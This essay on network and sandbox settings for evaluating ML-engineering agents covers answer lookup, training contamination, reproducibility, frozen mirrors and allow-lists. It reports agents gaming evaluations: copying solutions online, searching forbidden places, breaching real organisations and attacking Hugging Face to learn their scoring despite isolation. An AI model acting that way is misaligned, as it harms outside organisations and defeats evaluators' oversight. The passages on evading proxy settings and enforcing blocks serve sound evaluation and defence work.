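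More capable agents may look up answers more often. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* (2025) reports that, of the models it tested, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges with solutions they found online, and the newer GPT-5 did so more often. There were only four such cases, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so.

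#### Blocking, logging or writing new tasks

Blocking a few sites is unlikely to stop answer lookup completely. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, although its owners restrict access to the original. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a marker that helps AI developers keep test questions out of their training data. Blocking Hugging Face lowered the agents' overall scores much less than switching off search did. This fits the small number of affected questions, but any answers on other sites also remained available.

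For ML tasks, blocking all of Hugging Face would also block DistilBERT and thousands of datasets, so an evaluator would have to block individual pages, such as copies of the test data. Package registries can also leak solutions. In CAISI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, o3 sometimes found a newer version of the library it had to repair and read how the maintainers had fixed the bug. This is a good reason to close the network for bug-fixing tasks, provided the evaluator has installed the necessary packages beforehand. The risk is smaller for training a classifier, because a newer version of scikit-learn doesn't contain the solution to a Kaggle competition.

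Logging is often enough if lookup is rare and the evaluator records everything the agent does. NIST suggests discarding affected runs when violations are rare, and making the check for violations part of the scoring when they are common. It also recommends telling agents exactly what they may not do. CAISI had not told its agents that they couldn't search for Cybench solutions, and one of its rules for another test was so broad that it banned research a human expert would normally do.

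Evaluators can also check beforehand how exposed a task is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The search results contained the correct answer for 25.3% of the questions, but for only 13.8% did they also share enough wording with the question for it to count as exposed. The 13.8% figure is more useful because a short answer can appear on an unrelated page by chance.

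If the evaluator writes a new task and keeps it private, the agent has no published solution to find, so it can use the open web much as an engineer would. But new tasks take more work to make, and they don't come with human scores as Kaggle competitions do.

### Solutions learned in training

Closing the network does nothing about contamination. Chan and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. For a document of *n* tokens, they calculated

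familiarity = (1/n) Σ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing all the earlier ones. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. Familiarity with a competition was not correlated with GPT-4o's score on it.

They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones. If it had relied on recognising competitions by name, the second figure should have been lower.

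The test could still have missed a difference of about two points, because the standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0. A model might also recognise a competition from its data rather than its description. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of the dataset from Kaggle's well-known Titanic competition after seeing the first few. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models.

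Newer models can answer from memory many questions meant to require search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents really search or only confirm what they already know. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, without tools. The model may have seen the questions and answers in training, or it may have learned the underlying facts from ordinary web pages. Only the first is contamination, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

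The same researchers let the models search again but removed every document that supported an answer. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, well below its score without tools, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. So an agent can do worse with a poor search collection than with none, at least on questions like these. An evaluator who removes too many pages from a saved copy of the web could similarly lower an agent's score.

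Using tasks published after a model's training cut-off addresses contamination better than any network setting. Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new Kaggle competitions to MLE-bench. The evaluator would then have to rerun older models on the new set to compare them fairly, and a single attempt at all 75 competitions already takes 1,800 GPU hours.

### Results that change with the web

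An evaluator who repeats a run months later may get a different score because the web has changed. Han and colleagues simulated an older web by limiting Perplexity's agents to pages published before each question set's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, the agents scored consistently lower than they did with the current web. Later pages had apparently helped them, perhaps because some contained copies or discussions of the questions. The date filter was imperfect because it relied on page information that was sometimes missing.

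Their own study may be hard to repeat for the same reason. They asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face to be removed or restricted, and noted that this might affect attempts to reproduce their results.

ML tasks also depend on software and models that change, as the renamed argument in Transformers and the models that vanished from their hubs show. Temporary failures can affect evaluations too. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its agents. It warns that an outage in a supporting service, such as a package mirror, can make agents fail tasks and so distort the results. A local mirror therefore needs backups too.

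A closed network makes an evaluation only partly reproducible. The model usually still runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change it or refuse requests. Chan and colleagues couldn't evaluate Gemini 1.5 Pro because the service repeatedly blocked its output. Scores also vary by chance between runs of an identical setup.

To make runs repeatable, evaluators need to fix the versions of everything the agent uses. A frozen mirror does this while keeping the resources available. Evaluators also need to report their settings. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other evaluators' published logs that they had run it without.

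Repeatability also matters more for some purposes than others. An evaluator comparing this year's models with last year's needs the same conditions for both, but one predicting how an agent would perform for an engineer today should use today's packages and web pages, because the engineer will use them too.

### Harm to other organisations

In 2026, agents under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers a July attack on Hugging Face that a large group of OpenAI's agents likely carried out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

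Both companies then restricted their agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service despite network limits. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

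The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches Anthropic disclosed both began in cybersecurity evaluations. Agents in these evaluations have tools and instructions for attacking computers, which an agent training a classifier would not normally get. But ML evaluations carry some of the same risk, because any agent may look for ways to raise its score. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents searched for existing solutions in places their tasks did not allow, both inside and outside the sandbox.

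These cases also show that a rule against internet access is not enough if the sandbox doesn't enforce it. The evaluator has to control the connection from outside the agent's reach and test the restrictions before each evaluation. Reading logs afterwards is a weaker safeguard against breaches than against answer lookup, because an evaluator can discard a score that an agent got by copying but can't undo a breach. A person or an automated system therefore has to monitor the agent during the run and be able to stop it.

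Network limits don't prevent damage to the evaluator's own machines. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that crashed its host's operating system with an ordinary file search. Closing the network would not have prevented the crash, though stronger isolation between the sandbox and the host might have.

Possible harm to others is the strongest reason not to connect agents directly to the open internet, but a much weaker reason to deny them packages and models. DeepSeek sets network permissions separately for each task, so one agent can install Python packages while the sandbox rejects all other traffic. It can also change the permissions when the task moves to a new stage. An ML agent mostly needs to download files and seldom needs to send anything out. If the evaluator's server has a copy of DistilBERT, the agent can get it there without contacting Hugging Face.

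## Which sandbox settings represent which kind of work

Engineers routinely fetch packages, model weights and information over the internet, but evaluators have good reasons to limit an agent's network access. To choose a setting, an evaluator has to know which resources would change the agent's score and what the score will be used for.

### From practice to sandbox

The case for giving an agent what engineers have rests on three premises:

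1. The score should predict how the agent would perform in real work.
2. Engineers doing that work can use the resource.
3. Withholding the resource would change the agent's score.

If all three hold, the sandbox should offer the resource.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls how well a score predicts performance in deployment "predictive criterion validity." A researcher would measure it by comparing agents' scores with an outside result, such as how often a company accepts the agents' work. The paper notes that AI evaluators have paid little attention to this kind of validity.

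The resources that matter are those an agent would have at work. The resources engineers use are good evidence of what these are, because an agent running on an engineer's machine can usually reach whatever she can. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent called Faraday, and one of its design principles is to allow the agent "the same context and affordances a human would have" in AI research.

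*WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents on company work, shows that the environment can change an agent's score. When two experts separately built environments for the same task, agents' pass rates differed by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with a gap of 19.8 points between the strongest and weakest agents. The comparison doesn't show which resources caused the difference. But extra materials did no harm as long as the agent found the evidence it needed, so an evaluator who is unsure about a resource can probably include it safely.

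### Four objections

#### An agent may already know what a person looks up

A student in the Stanford study went online to check where a `LIMIT` clause belongs, which a language model would normally get right without searching. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether search helps with harder work. It gave agents 26 engineering tasks, six of them in ML, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could search and read a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, but they could not download packages, code, data or models.

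Five models attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without. Offering search raised the average reward by 0.003 (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is the estimated best result for a task.

Agents used search in only 13% of the attempts that allowed it. For five of the tasks, the researchers therefore told two of the models to research earlier work before writing code. These models searched in 79 of 80 attempts and scored the same, on average, as agents that got a matching instruction but no web access. In the attempts the researchers reviewed, agents used 180 ideas from the web in their final work, and 132 of these also appeared in the same model's offline attempts.

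This is strong evidence that agents need little help with well-known methods. But they also used the web to look up facts about the software and hardware in the sandbox. One agent had already planned a faster GPU program when it looked up the exact syntax of an instruction, and it had a faster working version nine minutes later. Other agents looked up function signatures they were missing for the database DuckDB and got their code working within minutes.

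Cole and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that public methods don't solve. On the tasks where they tried the closest public tools, none scored above 0.259 out of 1. Search might help more with routine work, where someone has already published a fix. The experiment also didn't test the effect of downloading packages or model weights, which agents could not do in either condition.

#### Equal results matter more than equal means

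A company that wants a classifier cares whether it works, and probably not whether the agent read the same pages an engineer would have. On this view, an evaluator should compare results and ignore how closely the sandbox resembles a workplace.

That is a good reason to leave out tools an agent doesn't need, such as a second screen. But some results depend on the resources available. For example, an agent without pretrained weights can't produce the classifier an engineer would get by fine-tuning DistilBERT.

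Success in a closed sandbox is also more informative than failure. An agent that does well offline would probably do well online too, although in three of the trials Cole and colleagues reviewed, agents lost two hours or more on ideas from the web that they later abandoned. If an agent fails offline, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the agent or the missing resource caused the failure. The log may help, for example if it shows that the agent tried to download a suitable model and got a connection error.

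#### Some workplaces are themselves closed

Banks, hospitals and defence companies may not let their computers connect to the public internet. A closed sandbox could then be the realistic choice.

However, engineers in such places may still have an internal registry and a second computer for reading documentation. An isolated machine with only a dataset would represent few of these workplaces. A sandbox with local copies of packages and models would represent them better.

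The same argument applies to closed workplaces, but their sandboxes should contain different resources. ARE-bench takes this approach, giving an agent network access only if the original researcher's agent had it.

#### The open web may contain the answer

If the solution to a public task is online, open internet access makes the task easier than a company's own problem, which usually has no published solution.

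Sandbox settings can have a large effect on coding evaluation scores. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites tests that Cursor, a code editor company, ran on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Cursor removed the repositories' history, which can contain later fixes, and blocked all network access except to package registries. One model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The agents could still download packages, so missing software is unlikely to explain the drop. Cursor made both changes at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

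*PACE* (2026) compares three levels of web access for a system that proves mathematical conjectures. The system completed 35.3% of proofs without the web, 39.2% with a date-limited collection of abstracts and 56.9% with the live web. The live web may have contained later proofs of the same results, but it also offered full papers, not just abstracts. The gap between the last two figures therefore can't be attributed to answer lookup alone.

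This objection is a reason to restrict the open web, but not to withhold packages, models or documentation from before the solution appeared.

### What a model's memory can replace

A resource matters less if an agent can do without it, so an evaluator should consider each one separately. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Resource | Can the model's memory replace it? | What the evaluator can supply |
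|---|---|---|
| Syntax reminders | Usually | Source code of the installed libraries |
| Documentation newer than the training cut-off | No | Saved documentation for the installed version |
| Issue threads | Only for older, common problems | Saved threads |
| Packages | Only small parts, by rewriting them | Preinstalled packages or a mirror |
| Pretrained weights | No | Copied files or a mirror |
| AI assistants | Mostly | Access to another model, if the work requires it |
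| Colleagues | No | A written account of the team's decisions |

An evaluator can install old library versions so that the agent doesn't need new documentation. If the sandbox has a version of Transformers from before the maintainers renamed `evaluation_strategy`, the name the model learned in training will work. This makes the task more reliable, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can handle a change that engineers also have to handle.

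Saved documentation also has to match the installed software. In one *OWE-Bench* attempt, an agent used the web to implement a method meant to compute an exponential function faster. The installed code disables that method on the agent's GPU, and the agent's version ran 2–20% slower. The agent abandoned it after measuring its speed.

Issue threads are most useful when they are new. A model may have learned about a common TensorFlow error from 2017, but not about a conflict that appeared after its training ended. The agent can sometimes find the cause by reading the installed files and trying other versions, but it can only try versions available in the sandbox.

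An agent is itself a language model, but access to a second one could still help if the second is stronger or has a later training cut-off. The score would then measure the combined performance of both models, which is fine if a company would use them together but misleading if the evaluator wants to rank one of them.

Colleagues are the hardest resource to reproduce in a sandbox. An agent can't know from memory why a team rejected a dataset last year, and it can't find the reason online. An evaluator can write down the relevant decisions for the agent, but then the agent doesn't have to notice that it needs to ask about them.

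### Four sandbox settings

#### A closed machine

On a closed machine, the evaluator installs everything before the agent starts and turns off the network. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) describes such an evaluation, which also supplies a local library of references for eight tasks. According to the paper, the network is off because agents could otherwise look up solutions to published problems.

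Evaluations on a closed machine are cheap to run, easy to repeat and relatively safe, but the evaluator has to predict what the agent will need. An agent with an unusual but good idea may fail because the package it needs isn't installed.

By default, the sandbox in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) has a network connection while the system installs packages and downloads data, and loses it before the experiment starts. Other settings allow no connection, package installation only, or full access. The default could cause trouble in fine-tuning, because the Transformers library downloads weights when the code first loads a model. During setup, an agent would have to download every model it might use later.

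#### Frozen mirrors

Frozen mirrors let the agent choose packages, models and pages from copies that don't change. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark about security flaws in JavaScript packages, explains how to build one for packages. The evaluator runs a private registry using Verdaccio. When someone first installs a package, Verdaccio downloads it from npm, the public JavaScript registry, and keeps a copy. The installer writes a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package it installed, including dependencies. Anyone can later use the lockfile and the private registry to rebuild the same environment.

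The copies are necessary because packages disappear. For 37 of the security notices in *X.js*, the affected version was already gone from npm when the researchers collected their data.

This method saves only the packages that somebody has already installed. An agent may ask for others, so the evaluator needs a wider copy or a filter in front of the live registry. PyPI records when each file was uploaded, so a filter can hide anything newer than a chosen date. A filter needs much less storage than a full copy, but it can't provide a file its publisher has deleted.

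An evaluator can copy a chosen revision of each model repository from Hugging Face, including its model card. The median model downloaded in 2025 takes up less than a gigabyte, but the mean is about 42 gigabytes, so about fifty models of median size take up as much space as one of mean size.

A repository copied into the sandbox can leak answers through its history. *PROBE* (2026), which asks coding agents to find bugs, removes that history because it can include fixes made after the date of the copy. It also pins the version of every Python package.

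##### Copies of the web

A date-limited copy of the web is harder to build because pages change and search engines rank them using later information. One option is a stored crawl. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trained search agents on the ClueWeb22 crawl and tested them with live search. A stored crawl gives repeatable results, but an old one is of little use for software that has changed since. For example, a 2022 crawl can't contain the new name of an argument that the maintainers of Transformers renamed in 2024.

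Another option is to pay for a service that stores old versions of pages. Exa (2026), a search company, announced such a service in September 2026 as a research preview. The user picks a date and time, and the search returns pages as they stood then. Cole and colleagues used it for *OWE-Bench*, with the search tool running outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needed no connection.

A date limit has to cover several routes to information. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, applies the same limit to searches, direct page requests, downloads and stored results. If a record has a date but no time, agents can see it only after that day has ended. Searches match the query against the latest permitted version of each document. Otherwise, they could find a document because of words added later.

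Filtering by publication date alone can let in later information, because someone may edit a page after publishing it. Cole and colleagues tested this by having a model use search results to predict the outcomes of 150 questions from a betting site, after the outcomes were known. The model beat the market's earlier prices when the search results were filtered by publication date, which suggests that it had seen later information, but it only matched those prices when it used stored versions of the pages.

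The service returned something from the stored copy that was too new or had no clear date in 3 of 300 sessions searching for research papers and 1 of 300 searching for code libraries. It also slightly favoured papers and packages that became prominent later.

Search fees are small compared with model costs. *OWE-Bench* allows 50 searches and 100 page requests per attempt. These would cost at most $0.45 at Exa's listed prices for ordinary search ($7 per 1,000 searches and $1 per 1,000 pages), while GPT-6.1 Sol's model use cost about $52 per attempt. The dated service may have a different price. The larger cost is probably the evaluator's time to build the mirrors, test them for leaks and keep them running.

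#### An allow-list

An allow-list needs less preparation because the agent uses live sites that the evaluator has approved. *Arctic-SWE* describes a sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic except to the training system and to a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for the agent.

Setting variables inside the sandbox is a common way to send traffic through a proxy, but the agent can see and remove them. *Arctic-SWE* therefore blocks the traffic in the network itself. When each sandbox starts, it tests the block by trying to reach addresses where cloud computers get information about themselves, and the run stops if any address responds.

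An allow-list controls which sites an agent can reach, but not what it can download from them. An agent with access to Hugging Face can download DistilBERT, but also any copies of the test data that users have uploaded. The contents of a live registry also change, so a task may become easier or stop working between two evaluations.

#### The open web

If the agent can use the open web, the evaluator doesn't have to predict which online resources it will need. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that as agents improve, the real environment can become more valid and more efficient than an elaborate sandbox. The argument is most convincing for work that involves many websites, which take a lot of work to imitate.

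The open web is also the least repeatable setting and poses the greatest risk to other organisations. Some websites block automated visitors or show them CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), so an agent may get less from the web than a person would.

### An illustration: ten needs in eight hours

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent one GPU, eight hours and 20,000 labelled customer messages, about a tenth of them in Spanish. The agent has to fine-tune a classifier that finds complaints and deliver a script that runs it. The ten needs in this invented example are judgements about what could come up.

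The closed machine has the usual ML packages, the labelled messages and DistilBERT's weights. The frozen setting has mirrors of PyPI and of Hugging Face models and datasets, and saved documentation, forum pages and issue threads, all from one day last month. The allow-list permits the live versions of PyPI and Hugging Face's main site, and the last setting permits everything.

| Need | Closed machine | Frozen mirrors | Allow-list | Open web |
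|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working versions of PyTorch and Transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DistilBERT's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The current name of a training argument | Yes, in the installed code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A package for detecting a message's language | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pretrained model that handles Spanish | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model cards and licences of several candidates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
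| A public dataset of Spanish complaints | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An issue thread about a known version conflict | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bug fix released last week | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The team's view on whether a refund request is a complaint | No | No | No | No |
| **Needs met** | **3** | **8** | **8** | **9** |

Frozen mirrors and the allow-list meet the same number of needs, but only the mirrors include the issue thread and only the allow-list provides the recent fix. An evaluator could add GitHub to the allow-list to provide the thread, but this would also make a great deal of other people's code available.

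The count treats all needs as equally important, but they aren't. Without a model that handles Spanish, the agent will probably misclassify many of the Spanish messages. Missing licences might not lower its score on an accuracy test, but they could leave the company unable to use the result.

The closed machine looks worst partly because the evaluator prepared so little. If she also copied in a multilingual model, a few alternatives with their model cards, and the Spanish dataset, the machine would meet six needs. But she would have to know in advance that the Spanish messages matter, and noticing this may be one of the harder parts of the task.

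No network setting supplies the team's view on refunds. The evaluator can state it in one sentence of the instructions, which would raise every total by one.

### Settings for four purposes

#### Comparing models

An evaluator comparing models needs to test each one under the same conditions, even if the evaluations are months apart. Frozen mirrors are best for this. A closed machine is a good cheaper choice if the evaluator has checked that mirrors don't change scores on the same tasks.

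If the copies are older than the newest model's training cut-off, that model has been trained on material that the older models can't look up. Ideally, the copies are made after every model's cut-off but before the tasks are published. New models eventually make this impossible, and the evaluator then has to write new tasks, update the copies and rerun the older models.

The time limit has to stay the same too, because changing it can change which model scores higher. In *OWE-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable 5.2 led by about ten points at the full limit.

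#### Comparing agents with people

To compare AI systems with people, both need the same resources, hardware and time. The simplest arrangement is to write private tasks and let both use the web under supervision. If the tasks are public, both can use the same dated copies of online resources.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the people being compared with the agent may use AI assistants. Most developers now use them, so a comparison with people who work without AI is of little help in understanding the choice an employer faces today. It can still show how the agent's skill compares with an unaided person's.

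Old competition results are a weaker baseline. An evaluator could restore the packages, models and web pages from the time of a Kaggle competition, but she can't remove what the agent's model learned from later data.

#### Forecasting use inside a company

To predict how an agent would perform at one company, the evaluator should copy that company's conditions. She would first list what the company's agents can access, including the internal registry, approved models, shared code and written guidelines. She would then use the current version of each, because she would otherwise be testing the agent on software the company's engineers no longer use.

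The two experts' environments in *WorkWorlds* differed, so one person's idea of a realistic environment may not be reliable. The paper recommends consulting a board of experts and reporting how they chose the materials. For a forecast that covers many companies, an evaluator could run private tasks twice, once with only an internal mirror and once with the open web. Comparing the scores would show how much the forecast depends on a company's network rules.

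#### Estimating the most an agent could do

Some evaluators want to know what an agent could achieve with every advantage, for example to judge whether it could automate AI research. For them, the resources engineers normally use are too low a standard, and the agent should get anything that might help, including other models, long time limits and several attempts.

Ordinary limits on tokens, time and attempts can hide a lot of ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which performance kept rising as models processed more text, up to 50 million tokens. In *OWE-Bench*, every model tested at several time limits scored higher with more time. Taking the best of eight attempts instead of the average added 14 to 18 points for the seven strongest models. That gain depends on using the hidden grader's scores to pick the best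 attempt, and an agent choosing by its own test scores would get about half of it.

A longer time limit can affect an agent's score even when the agent doesn't use the extra time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour attempts finished within four hours. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of an agent's ability should therefore state a generous time limit, even if she expects the agent to stop early.

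The open web would offer the most help, but it is also the riskiest setting in which to run a highly capable agent. Broad frozen mirrors are a reasonable substitute. An evaluator who uses them should report the score as a lower bound, since the agent might have done better with the missing resources.
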